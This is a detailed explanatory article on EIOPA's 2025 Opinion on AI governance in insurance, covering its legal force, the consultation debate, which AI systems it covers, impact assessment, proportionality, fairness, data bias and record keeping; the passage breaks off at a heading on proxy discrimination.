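# EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI governance and risk management in insurance

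## What the Opinion is and what legal force it has

The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* explains how existing EU insurance law applies to artificial intelligence. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published the 17-page document on 6 August 2025. It covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those that price motor policies, sort claims or look for fraud.

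EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors, the authorities that oversee insurance in each member state, and not to the companies it concerns. Those companies are insurers and insurance intermediaries (mostly brokers and agents), and EIOPA calls both "undertakings". Supervisors pass EIOPA's expectations on to undertakings, and much of the argument about the Opinion concerns what happens when they do.

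EIOPA is an EU agency in Frankfurt and one of three European financial authorities, alongside the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). National bodies such as BaFin in Germany and the Central Bank of Ireland, not EIOPA, license insurers and inspect them day to day. EIOPA issued the Opinion in the name of its Board of Supervisors, on which the heads of these national bodies vote. Much of EIOPA's work is getting them to interpret EU law in the same way, which EU documents call "supervisory convergence".

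### The laws behind it

EIOPA draws on three main insurance and finance laws. Solvency II, a 2009 directive, sets how much capital insurers must hold and requires them to have an effective system of governance, internal controls, and sound data for calculating the money they set aside to pay future claims. The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), from 2016, covers how companies design, approve and sell insurance products, and obliges distributors to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), from 2022, requires financial companies to manage their information technology risks and to keep tested plans for continuing to operate when systems fail. EIOPA also cites the detailed Commission regulations made under Solvency II and the IDD.

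The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, applies to every sector and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices outright. It allows high-risk systems but subjects them to many duties, and this class includes systems used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The Act places only light duties on most other systems. EIOPA lists duties to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system and to promote AI literacy among staff, along with voluntary codes of conduct. Otherwise these systems remain under insurance law, most of which predates insurers' wide use of AI. EIOPA wrote the Opinion to explain how that law applies to them.

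### From expert group to final text

Before issuing the Opinion, EIOPA reported on big data in finance with its two sister authorities in 2018 and reviewed data analytics in motor and health insurance in 2019. In 2021 its expert group on digital ethics, made up of outside stakeholders, produced a report on principles for governing AI in insurance. EIOPA drew on that report for the Opinion and took the examples in the annex from it. They include indicators for judging a system's impact, records to keep, and measures of fairness. EIOPA labels them illustrations, not prescriptive guidance.

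EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the draft of the Opinion, is dated 10 February 2025. EIOPA opened the consultation on 12 February and took comments until 12 May (EIOPA, 2025). It published the final text in August, along with a Feedback Statement, in which it answers the main comments, and a longer Resolution of Comments.

Responses to the consultation differed. Insurance Europe, the federation of 39 national insurance associations, supported the Opinion's aim but criticised much of its execution in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). In its answer to the *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe praised a "pragmatic and proportionate approach" but wanted a clearer line between AI systems and traditional actuarial models. BETTER FINANCE, which represents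 investors and users of financial services, supported the draft in general but wanted it to require undertakings to carry out and document a proper assessment before treating an AI system as low risk. EIOPA's own Insurance and Reinsurance Stakeholder Group sent advice on the last day of the consultation, and IRSG (2025) reported "intense debate" among its members.

Respondents also disagreed about timing. According to *AI and insurance* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the Feedback Statement, some wanted EIOPA to wait for the AI Act's implementing measures and for Commission guidelines on AI in finance. Others replied that waiting for the Act would not help much because most AI systems fall outside its high-risk class.

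### Why EIOPA acted, and why in general terms

EIOPA set out its reasons in a separate paper, the *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), which is a cost-benefit assessment of issuing the Opinion. It is different from the impact assessments that EIOPA expects undertakings to make of their own AI systems.

EIOPA argued that without an Opinion, unclear expectations could discourage insurers from investing in AI, and supervisors in different member states might take different approaches. If guidance came later, undertakings might have to rebuild controls they had already paid for. Supervisors might also be unsure how the existing law applied. EIOPA expected an Opinion to create some compliance costs for undertakings and training costs for supervisors, but thought both would be limited because the underlying law already applied. It did not estimate any of these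 effects in euros. For every group, it lists the benefits of doing nothing as "no material impact". This slightly favours the case for acting, because doing nothing would avoid the compliance costs that EIOPA lists under acting.

EIOPA also chose general guidance over detailed rules for particular uses, such as claims handling or chatbots. Writing rules for every use would take extensive resources and would have to happen in stages, leaving some uses without rules for a long time. Detailed rules could also be expensive to follow, whereas general guidance lets undertakings fit controls to their own business and leaves room for the technology to change. EIOPA acknowledged that general measures may not be detailed enough for some uses, and that a lack of clarity about specific uses could discourage investment in them. It had given that same harm to investment as a reason for acting. The Opinion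 reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, and EIOPA kept open the option of more specific guidance later.

EIOPA's evidence that insurers were already using AI came from its May 2024 digitalisation report. Of the insurers that responded, 50% in non-life insurance used AI, and a further 30% expected to within three years. In life insurance, the figures were 24% and 39%.

More recent figures come from EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covers only systems that produce text, images or other content and draws on 347 undertakings in 25 countries. On 2 February 2026, EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) puts the share at 65%, with another 23% planning to adopt it within three years. This survey and the earlier one asked about different things,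 so 50% and 65% should not be read as a trend. About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices or helping programmers, and 36% were customer-facing. About 49% of the undertakings had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. The rest do not necessarily fall short of the Opinion, in which EIOPA expects every undertaking to define and document its approach to AI but allows it to do so within its existing risk framework.

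### An opinion compared with a guideline

The EIOPA Regulation, the 2010 law that created the agency, gives it instruments of different legal force. Under Article 16, EIOPA can issue guidelines, which national supervisors and financial institutions must make every effort to follow. Guidelines are subject to a "comply or explain" rule, under which each supervisor must tell EIOPA within two months whether it complies or intends to comply, and give its reasons if not. EIOPA then publishes the fact that the supervisor does not comply.

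EIOPA issued the AI Opinion under Article 29(1)(a). Article 29 gives EIOPA the task of building a common supervisory culture, and point (a) lists opinions to national supervisors as one way to do it. The Opinion has no comply-or-explain procedure, so a supervisor that disagrees with a paragraph does not have to file reasons or meet a deadline.

The Opinion imposes no legal obligations on insurers, so a supervisor that wants to order a change or impose a fine must base its decision on Solvency II, the IDD, DORA or the national rules that implement the directives.

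EIOPA also notes, in a footnote to the cost-benefit assessment, that undertakings must comply with the regulatory and supervisory framework their own authority applies under EU or national law. If a national supervisor copies EIOPA's expectations into its circulars or inspection programme, those expectations take on whatever legal force national law gives to such instruments. The Opinion can therefore carry more weight in one member state than in another, even though it is meant to promote convergence.

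### Does "should" create obligations?

In paragraph 2.7 of the draft, EIOPA stated that the Opinion "does not set out new requirements". Insurance Europe doubted that the rest of the text bore this out. Its argument has four steps:

1. EIOPA repeatedly writes that undertakings "should" do something.
2. Solvency II, the IDD and the other laws that EIOPA cites do not explicitly cover everything that follows the word.
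3. Supervisors, or the undertakings they oversee, may read these sentences as obligations.
4. Undertakings would then face new requirements in practice, whatever paragraph 2.7 promises.

The federation asked EIOPA to delete any element that the cited laws do not explicitly cover or, failing that, to label it as a suggestion rather than a legal requirement or supervisory expectation. It also wanted each section to show which law each expectation came from. Insurance Europe (2025) repeated the warning about binding effect in a public statement three days after the consultation closed.

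One sentence of the draft used stronger language than "should". Paragraph 3.5 said that undertakings "shall develop" proportionate measures for the responsible use of AI, and EIOPA changed this to "should develop" in the final text. Insurance Europe's proposed rewrite of that sentence kept "shall" but replaced "responsible use" with operation "in accordance with sectoral law". The federation may therefore have objected less to the word "shall" than to a duty that legislators had not already imposed.

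The main question is therefore whether EIOPA's expectations have a legal basis, and here the answer is less clear. For example, the Commission's Solvency II regulation requires insurers to keep "adequate and orderly records" of their business and internal organisation. EIOPA concludes that undertakings should keep appropriate records of training data, testing data and modelling methods, so that others can trace and reproduce the results. The regulation doesn't mention such records, but it is a general rule, and general rules rarely name the technology they apply to. Records of a model that sets premiums hardly seem adequate if nobody could use them to reconstruct where the model came from. The same inference seems strained for a bought-in tool that summarises meetings. Whether EIOPA is applying the law or adding to it therefore depends on the case. Requiring explicit coverage in the law,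 as Insurance Europe does, would rule out much ordinary legal interpretation as well as any real additions.

EIOPA's own papers support the federation's view of how people will read the text. The cost-benefit assessment lists as a benefit that "compliance by the industry with the provisions of the Opinion" will reduce the need for supervisors to intervene, and the word "compliance" implies a requirement rather than a suggestion. Lawyers who advise insurers read the Opinion in a similar way. Ryan and Lenihan, of the Irish firm William Fry, tell clients that undertakings "are expected to remain compliant with evolving regulatory expectations", and DLA Piper writes that operators must start and consolidate their compliance plans, with the Opinion as one item in a wider set of rules.

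According to DLA Piper, EIOPA replied in the Feedback Statement that the Opinion introduces no new obligations and only guides the interpretation of existing law, and that "should" is the usual word in its guidance documents and does not imply a binding duty. EIOPA also edited the text, and now states in paragraph 2.8 that the Opinion does not alter the scope of existing insurance law. Insurance Europe had complained about a reference to records that "should" be kept for high-risk uses, and the final version refers to records that "could be kept" for "higher risk" uses. EIOPA added that undertakings may rely on their existing risk management frameworks.

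EIOPA did not make the main change the federation asked for. Most sections of the Opinion still open with a paragraph citing legal articles and then list expectations, without showing which article each expectation rests on or which expectations go beyond all of them.

EIOPA's answer is legally correct, because an opinion under Article 29 cannot create a duty for an insurer, whatever verbs it uses. It is a weaker guide to what supervisors will do. An insurer that departs from an expectation can probably expect its supervisor to ask how it meets the underlying law by other means, and preparing even a good reply costs time and money. The Actuarial Association of Europe was more favourable and had credited the draft with avoiding "unnecessary additional requirements", though that wording does not rule out necessary ones.

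EIOPA's position looks weakest for companies that some of the cited laws do not cover, such as small insurance brokers. Solvency II governs insurers, and DORA exempts small and medium-sized intermediaries. DLA Piper reports EIOPA's answer that citing these laws does not change whom they cover, but that operators not subject to them must still apply principles such as fairness, human oversight and data governance in a proportionate way. The IDD does bind brokers and gives a basis for fair treatment of customers, but a duty to govern training data is much harder to find in it. If the law firm has reported the answer accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the promise of no new obligations. Under the rule of proportionality, EIOPA's expectations for low-impact systems are "very limited", which reduces the problem but does not provide the missing legal basis.

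### Two authorities for one insurer

Insurance Europe had a separate concern about who would supervise insurers' use of AI. The AI Act envisages that national financial supervisors will also enforce the Act in their sector, but the federation wrote in May 2025 that some countries had already indicated they would probably assign this role to their data protection authority or another body. An insurer in one of those countries could answer to one authority for its high-risk systems and to another for everything EIOPA's Opinion covers. A company that sells both health and motor cover might build its two pricing models with the same team and tools, then have to explain them to two regulators with different approaches.

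The overlap may go further than the federation described. EIOPA notes that the IDD and Solvency II apply to all AI systems in insurance, including high-risk ones, and that it left high-risk systems out of the Opinion only to avoid regulatory complexity. If a country appoints a separate AI authority, the insurance supervisor would therefore still oversee a health insurer's pricing model under Solvency II, while the AI authority would enforce the AI Act. EIOPA could not have settled this in the Opinion, because member states choose their own authorities. It commits only to working with national supervisors on a smooth implementation of the rules.

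### Since August 2025

In October, the actuaries reaffirmed their support in the *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). It is much harder to see from outside how national supervisors use the Opinion in inspections. The commentator Lehtmets, writing about EIOPA's third report on the IDD, notes that supervisors struggle to investigate the advice AI tools give to consumers, because answers vary between models and over time. Sometimes a screenshot is the only evidence. Lehtmets also thinks companies can meet many of the AI Act's governance requirements by adjusting their existing IDD procedures, and considers the Opinion useful guidance for that.

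EIOPA still maintains that the task is to apply existing principles consistently. In a later text that refers to the survey results, it wrote, "The challenge today is not to create entirely new rules." However, on 13 April 2026 its chair, Petra Hielkema, wrote to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission to request targeted clarifications of the AI Act for insurance. *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026) endorsed the request two days later. Any such change could also alter the Opinion's scope, because EIOPA defined that scope by what the Act leaves over.

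In the Opinion, EIOPA also said that it envisaged more detailed work on specific AI systems or issues. The closest it has come so far is a joint statement with the EBA and ESMA, issued on 31 July 2026 (EIOPA, 2026), which covers the whole financial sector and does not explain how an insurer should run a claims model or a motor tariff. It addresses the technology risks, mainly cyberattacks, posed by frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. In the *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three authorities warn that AI tools could find and exploit weaknesses quickly, including in infrastructure that many companies share, and encourage financial companies to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage such threats. According to *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026), in the Polish trade paper Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa,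 the authorities also want companies and supervisors to use the statement as a basis for dialogue, and oversight of critical technology suppliers under DORA is to take AI risks into account.

The next fixed date is August 2027, two years after publication, when EIOPA will review national supervisors' practices to judge how far they have converged. The review does not cover undertakings, and it is the closest the Opinion comes to a follow-up mechanism. A supervisor that has ignored the Opinion does not have to explain this to EIOPA now, but may end up discussing it during the review.

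## Which AI systems are covered and how much control each needs

To find out what EIOPA expects for a piece of software, an undertaking must first determine whether the software is an AI system and whether the AI Act bans it or classes it as high-risk. If it is an AI system that is neither banned nor high-risk, the undertaking assesses how much the system could affect customers and the undertaking's own business, and chooses controls in proportion to that impact.

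### Is it an AI system?

EIOPA uses the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. An AI system runs on a machine, operates with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to. The inference requirement is the hard part to apply. A program that adds €50 to the premium of every driver under 25 because an employee wrote that rule does not infer, but one that calculates the amount from past claims may well do so.

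This matters to insurers because of the generalised linear model (GLM), their standard statistical tool for setting prices. A simple GLM for motor claims might look like this:

log(expected claims per year) = b0 + b1 × (driver is under 25) + b2 × (driver lives in a city)

A computer estimates the weights b0, b1 and b2 from past claims. Because of the logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the predicted number of claims. Suppose the base rate is 0.05 claims a year, being under 25 multiplies it by 1.8, and living in a city multiplies it by 1.2. The model then predicts 0.108 claims a year for a young city driver. If the average claim costs €3,000, the expected cost is €324 a year. An actuary can read the effect of age directly from the model.

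The Commission's guidelines on the definition suggest that it doesn't cover GLMs, although a GLM learns its weights from data and so could meet the definition on a literal reading. In a paragraph that EIOPA quotes in a footnote, the guidelines exclude systems used to improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that these models can infer, but thinks they do not go beyond "basic data processing". One sign of this is many years of established use.

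The Commission's exclusion of linear and logistic regression is a good argument for leaving out generalised linear models (GLMs) too. Both methods are special cases of the GLM, and insurers have priced with GLMs for decades. But the Commission names only those two methods, and it describes the excluded systems as ones that speed up optimisation, which does not fit a motor tariff well.

During the consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe told EIOPA that GLMs are generally considered outside the definition and asked it to confirm this. EIOPA added the footnote but did not mention GLMs, so the association repeated its request in October 2025. Nine months later, it took the question to the Commission. The summary in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) asks for confirmation that GLMs and several other transparent methods, including mortality tables,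 fall outside the definition.

The actuaries had also asked how to treat a GLM that is part of a more complex system. For example, a machine-learning model might group postcodes into risk zones, which a GLM then uses to set prices. EIOPA did not answer this question. It seems safer to treat the combination as an AI system, since the machine-learning part affects what customers pay.

For most of the systems in the Opinion, the AI label matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In paragraph 2.10, EIOPA points out that insurance law already requires adequate and proportionate controls on mathematical models, whether or not they count as AI. A motor insurer that persuades its supervisor that its GLM isn't AI avoids the expectations specific to AI, but it still has to govern the model, check its data and explain its prices under Solvency II and the IDD.

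Whether a model counts as an AI system matters much more in life and health insurance. If a GLM that prices life cover counts as one, it is probably high-risk, with all the duties that follow; otherwise the AI Act does not apply to it.

### Is it banned or high-risk?

The AI Act's bans will affect few insurers. One that could affect them prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An insurer could not use such a system to monitor its call-centre staff. The same software would be high-risk, rather than banned, if used on customers who phone in claims. Tools for screening job applicants are also high-risk.

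The high-risk use that matters most to insurers is risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out its scope. A system is high-risk if it does either risk assessment or pricing, so a model that only decides whom to accept is covered even if another model sets the premium. The category includes private long-term care insurance and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. It excludes motor insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products.

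The draft also counts accident insurance as health insurance. If a motor insurer sells personal accident cover alongside its car policies, its model for the accident cover could therefore be high-risk while its model for the car policies is not. Hadjistyllis objects to this kind of result and wants the Commission to look at the risk a model assesses, not the legal form of the product.

The Opinion covers AI systems that handle claims, even in health insurance, because the Commission considers checking whether a claim is valid, or deciding how much to pay, different from assessing risk or setting a price. A system that helps decide whether a health insurer pays for an operation is therefore covered, while one that sets the premium for the same policy is not. The claims decision may well matter more to a sick policyholder.

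The actuaries would also like classification to depend on how autonomously a system acts. The draft rules this out: the European Commission looks at the intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not make a listed system low-risk. However, Article 6(3) of the AI Act provides an exception for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system (possibly the insurer itself), can use the exception if the system does one of four things:

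- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting life insurance applications by document type.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of an underwriter's letter.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the internal guidelines that apply to an application.

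The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or economic situation. Pricing individual life cover is largely profiling, so the exception will rarely apply to a pricing model. It is more useful for the administrative tools used alongside one, but the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A document sorter that also ranked applicants' medical records by usefulness would not qualify for the exception.

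Providers judge for themselves whether a system meets the conditions for the exception, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A system that qualifies for the exception is not high-risk, so the Opinion covers it.

The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that concern insurers. It also simplified registration under Article 6(3) without abolishing it. An insurer that puts a high-risk system into use before the new date has to comply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Insurers refit their pricing models regularly, so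 whether those models must comply may depend on what counts as a significant change.

Solvency II and the IDD still apply to a life insurer's pricing model, but the Opinion does not, and the AI Act duties meant to cover it are still a year away. Some older models may never have to meet those duties. For now, supervisors have more guidance on AI in motor pricing than in life pricing, even though legislators considered life pricing more dangerous.

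Which systems count as high-risk could also change. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that the list of high-risk uses can change. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Assessing the impact

Once an undertaking knows that the Opinion covers a system, it assesses the system's impact. EIOPA lists the criteria in paragraphs 3.3 and 3.4, and added several of them after the consultation.

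| What the undertaking considers | Draft or final text |
|---|---|
| **Impact on customers** | |
| Whether the system processes data on a large scale | Draft |
| How sensitive the data is | Draft |
| How far the system can act autonomously | Draft |
| Possible harm to the individual | Draft mentioned only the right to non-discrimination; final text makes that an example |
| Whether the line of business is compulsory or important for financial inclusion | Draft |
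| How many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones | Added |
| Whether it is consumer-facing or purely internal | Added |
| Whether underwriting requires certain personal data, such as age | Added |
| **Impact on the undertaking** | |
| Whether critical activities depend on it | Draft |
| Effect on finances, such as claims, premiums or solvency ratios | Draft |
| Effect on legal obligations | Draft |
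| Risk to reputation | Draft |

A system counts as purely internal only if it involves no decisions that directly affect customers. A fraud score that only employees see would not qualify if they use it to hold back payments.

EIOPA gives no weights or thresholds, so two insurers could assess the same system differently. One criterion could count either for or against a system. If an insurer needs a customer's age to underwrite a policy, that could count against the system because age is personal data and a possible ground of discrimination, or in its favour because the insurer has a legitimate reason to use it. EIOPA probably wanted to acknowledge that insurers can't price some risks without such data, but the paragraph does not explain what an insurer should conclude.

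Annex I offers further indicators, which the draft grouped under the headings "severity" (roughly, how bad a harm would be) and "likelihood" (how probable it is). The actuaries worried that these headings would push undertakings to put numbers on things they could judge better in words. The worry has some merit, because it's hard to see what a severity score of 3 or a likelihood score of 2 would mean for a chatbot that occasionally gives a customer the wrong deadline, even though the scores look precise. EIOPA says only that undertakings "may" use the indicators, so an insurer can write a paragraph instead.

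### Choosing controls to match

The undertaking then uses the result to choose its controls, which may cover fairness, data, records, explainability, human oversight and technical robustness. EIOPA expects very little for low-impact systems and more as the risk rises. Proportionality applies to each control in the Opinion, so an undertaking can apply some controls more strictly than others to the same system.

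EIOPA's draft based the choice of controls on the "nature, scale, and complexity" of the use of AI, but the final text bases it on the impact assessment. That is an improvement, because complexity is a poor guide to harm. A very simple model that wrongly refuses claims can do more harm than a very complex one that only transcribes phone calls. A second change makes the assessment itself proportionate. A system with minimal expected impact needs only a "relatively simple and streamlined" assessment, while one with greater impact needs a fuller one.

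### Three invented cases

An insurer trains a machine-learning model to predict mortality from age, health, occupation and smoking, and uses the predictions to set individual life insurance premiums. The model is an AI system, and pricing life insurance is a high-risk use. The exception in Article 6(3) of the AI Act is unavailable because the model profiles people by evaluating their health. The Opinion excludes high-risk systems, so the insurer does not apply EIOPA's two steps to this model.

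It might be sensible to take them anyway. Solvency II already requires proportionate governance of the model, and its impact would be high under EIOPA's criteria because it uses health data and a mistake could leave a family without affordable cover. Much of the work would probably also help when the AI Act's duties start.

An insurer with 400,000 motor customers might replace its generalised linear model for pricing with a machine-learning model that combines thousands of small decision trees. The new model is an AI system because it infers prices from data and goes well beyond linear regression. Motor pricing is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Opinion applies.

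The impact is high on most criteria. The model affects many customers, some of them vulnerable, and produces quotes without a person reviewing each one. The law requires drivers to have liability insurance, so they cannot go without it if the price is unfair. Postcodes could stand in for ethnicity. A pricing error could also cost the insurer a lot of money before anyone notices. The insurer should therefore expect its supervisor to look for substantial controls in all six areas, including tests of how prices differ between groups and people with the authority to withdraw the model.

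If the insurer had kept its GLM, it could argue that the Opinion did not apply. But most of these concerns would remain, and its supervisor could still ask about them.

**An internal tool that summarises meetings.** The same insurer buys software that writes short notes from recordings of staff meetings. The tool generates content, so it is an AI system, and summarising meetings is not a high-risk use. The assessment could fit on half a page because the tool is internal, makes no decisions about customers, and would cause little trouble if it stopped working. A rule about which meetings staff may record and a reminder to check the notes might be enough.

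The answer changes if the claims team starts using the tool, so the insurer needs to reassess it even though the software is the same. The team's meetings may cover customers' injuries, which makes the data sensitive, and an error in the notes could end up in a claim file and affect a payment.

A summariser that is part of a general-purpose assistant may be classified differently. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Taken literally, this could move an office assistant out of the Opinion's scope and into the AI Act's high-risk class, the strictest the Act permits. An insurer buying such an assistant should check which uses the provider excludes.

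### The insurer's size or the harm to people

The actuaries thought the draft was unclear about what controls should be proportionate to. Solvency II bases proportionality on the nature, scale and complexity of an insurer's operations, whereas EIOPA's earlier work on digital ethics based it on the risk of harm to individuals. The actuaries gave the example of a small insurer whose AI system for managing claims could materially affect policyholders' lives. Light controls could be enough for this insurer under a size test, but not under a harm test.

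In the final text, EIOPA now bases the assessment mainly on the potential impact of "the specific AI system" on customers and on the undertaking, so even a small insurer needs strong controls on a system that could do serious harm. Size still affects how an insurer organises those controls, and EIOPA continues to cite the Solvency II test. A small insurer might give one experienced employee a job that a large insurer would give to a committee.

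However, one of the new criteria, the number of customers affected, partly brings size back, because a small insurer has fewer customers. If an insurer with 3,000 home insurance customers has a system that wrongly rejects a claim for a house fire, the family loses as much as it would with an insurer that has three million. The number of customers is a reasonable guide to total harm, but it shouldn't offset severe harm to each person, and EIOPA does not explain how to weigh the two. In their October 2025 note, the actuaries called the insurer's characteristics and the impact on customers "complementary" dimensions, which leaves the same problem unsolved.

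Some of their members wanted undertakings to consider vulnerable customers and financial literacy. EIOPA did add vulnerable customers to the criteria, but not financial literacy.

### Does the discrimination criterion catch everything?

Insurance Europe objected that any system that directly or indirectly affects customers could discriminate. It argued that if that possibility counted, undertakings would have to class all such systems as high-risk.

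The objection is partly about terminology, because only the AI Act can make a system high-risk in the legal sense. EIOPA asks undertakings to consider discrimination alongside other factors, so a risk of discrimination does not automatically decide the result. But the federation is right that the mere possibility of discrimination is useless for telling systems apart. A chatbot that gives out office opening hours and a model that refuses claims could both treat some customers worse, the chatbot perhaps by misunderstanding their accents. The two systems differ in how likely the harm is and how much it would matter.

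EIOPA widened the criterion to any adverse impact on the individual and kept discrimination as the example. It also added the distinction between consumer-facing and internal uses that the federation had asked for. This distinction helps at the bottom of the scale but is less useful in the middle, where the chatbot and the claims model are both consumer-facing. There, an undertaking has to rely on the other criteria and its own judgement.

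Insurance Europe also complained that large-scale data processing and sensitive data do not appear as principles in the AI Act. This point is weaker, because EIOPA bases the Opinion on insurance law and the federation itself did not want the Opinion to extend the AI Act's requirements to other systems. Its objection that the draft's proportionality test was "vague and undefined" is stronger. Linking controls to the impact assessment makes the test clearer, but without thresholds an insurer still can't be sure that its supervisor will agree with the result.

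### Showing that a system is low-risk

Out of concern for customers, BETTER FINANCE asked for a documented assessment before any system counts as low-risk. Commain, in *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation on the Opinion*, warned that seemingly trivial internal uses of AI could disrupt services. Software that sorts incoming post, for example, makes no decisions about anyone, but if it sends claims to the wrong department, customers may wait weeks for their money.

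EIOPA's criteria can deal with internal AI tools, because undertakings have to consider whether critical activities depend on a system as well as whether customers see it. EIOPA also expects them to assess every system within the Opinion's scope, so they can't assume that an internal tool is harmless.

EIOPA did not clearly accept the other half of the request. Insurers must document their overall approach to AI, but paragraphs 3.2 to 3.6 do not require a written assessment for each system. The sample records in Annex I include a description of the impact assessment, but EIOPA offers them as an example for higher-risk uses. An insurer may therefore have no record of why it judged a system to be low-risk.

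Commain asked how supervisors could review a risk assessment without proper documentation, and a good answer is hard to find. An insurer's mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in the systems it has judged low-risk. The AI Act is stricter, requiring a provider that wants to exempt a listed system under Article 6(3) to write down its reasons. Full documentation for every meeting summariser would be excessive, but it would take little effort to include a line or two in a list of the insurer's AI systems on what each one does and why its impact is low.

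## Fairness, data and record keeping

An undertaking can decide how strictly to apply the controls on fairness, data and records in paragraphs 3.12 to 3.24 once it knows how much impact a system could have. EIOPA does not match each expectation to an article, but the laws it cites correspond to the expectations roughly as follows.

| What EIOPA expects | Law it cites | What that law covers |
|---|---|---|
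| Fair treatment, monitoring of outcomes, redress | IDD, Article 17 | Acting honestly, fairly and professionally in customers' best interests |
| Complete, accurate and appropriate data | Solvency II, Article 82 | Data for calculating technical provisions, the money set aside for future claims |
| Complete, accurate and appropriate data | Solvency II regulation, Article 260 | Policies on the sufficiency and quality of data for underwriting and reserving |
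| Complete, accurate and appropriate data | IDD product regulation, Article 6 | Testing of insurance products |
| Records that make a model reproducible and traceable | Solvency II regulation, Article 258 | Records of the insurer's business and internal organisation |
| Records that make a model reproducible and traceable | IDD product regulation, Article 9 | Records of how a company approved a product |

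### Fair treatment and redress

The duty to treat customers fairly predates the AI Act. As the Italian lawyer Cimini points out in *La governance del rischio AI nell'opinion di EIOPA* (2025), it comes from Article 17 of the IDD. EIOPA concludes from this duty that undertakings should write ethics and fairness into their policies, train the relevant staff, and regularly monitor how their AI systems affect customers. In the draft, EIOPA also expected them to audit the outcomes, but in the final text it expects this only "where appropriate".

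EIOPA also refers to its 2023 statement on differential pricing, which describes pricing practices it considers unfair to customers. AI can make some unfair pricing easier, for example by estimating who is unlikely to shop around. A driver who never compares quotes might then pay €480 while another with the same risk pays €400. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in insurance advised insurers to avoid pricing that aims to charge customers the most they are willing to pay. It gave the same advice about claims, where an insurer could use AI to find the lowest payment a customer would accept.

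The Opinion says that customers harmed by an AI system should be able to seek redress. EIOPA explains in a footnote that insurers' existing complaints procedures would normally be enough, without a separate channel for AI. The draft used a broader term, offering redress to customers "negatively affected" by a system. That would include a driver with three recent accidents whose premium goes up because of an accurate pricing model, though it would be odd to call this harm.

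Commain argued that redress would protect customers only if undertakings also had to tell them which AI systems they used for a product, what data those systems used and how. This seems right, because a customer who gets a high quote without knowing that a model set it has little reason to suspect an error. EIOPA did not add such a duty to the paragraph on redress, and it expects undertakings to explain an AI system's influence on a decision only when the customer asks.

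The Actuarial Association of Europe wanted EIOPA to distinguish redress for customers from internal feedback for correcting the model. If a complaints handler overturns the wrongful refusal of a claim, that customer gets the money, but the model may repeat the error on similar claims unless someone tells the team that maintains it. EIOPA did not take up the distinction, although regular monitoring should catch some of these errors.

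### From "free of bias" to "reasonable efforts"

In the draft, EIOPA wanted training and testing data to be "accurate, complete, representative and free of bias". Insurance Europe replied that completely unbiased data "seems unrealistic", because a bias may become apparent only after a model has processed the data or someone has examined its results.

Suppose an insurer trains a fraud model on past investigations, and its investigators checked claims from one district twice as often as claims from elsewhere. They will have found more fraud there, even if the true rate was the same everywhere. The records could all be accurate, and the insurer might notice the problem only when the model starts to flag too many honest claims from that district.

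The actuaries thought it would be "more practical" to ask insurers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to identify and mitigate bias, though they did not call the standard unrealistic. They noted that some biases are unknown or unavoidable, particularly in systems bought from others or trained on large internet datasets. They also found the draft inconsistent, because one paragraph called for data without bias while another called for insurers to assess and correct biases.

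In the final text, EIOPA asks for "reasonable efforts to remove biases" and drops the word "representative". This brings the Opinion close to the expert group's 2021 recommendation of "reasonable efforts to monitor and mitigate biases". The draft was therefore stricter than the expert group's report, which EIOPA drew on.

The new wording is more realistic, but EIOPA still does not define bias. Claims data shows that young drivers have more accidents, and a motor insurer would not want to remove that pattern. Insurance Europe had suggested "unwanted bias" as a fallback, which would at least have made clear that some differences between groups belong in the data.

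Commain accepted that unbiased data is often hard to obtain and would allow some leeway for minor internal tools, as long as the undertaking could prove that it understood how flaws in the data affected the results. But he thought the undertaking should abandon the project if the data is bad enough. In the Opinion, EIOPA expects undertakings to document and address the limitations of their data, which could lead a careful insurer to abandon a project, but it does not specify when an insurer should do so.

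### Proxy discrimination

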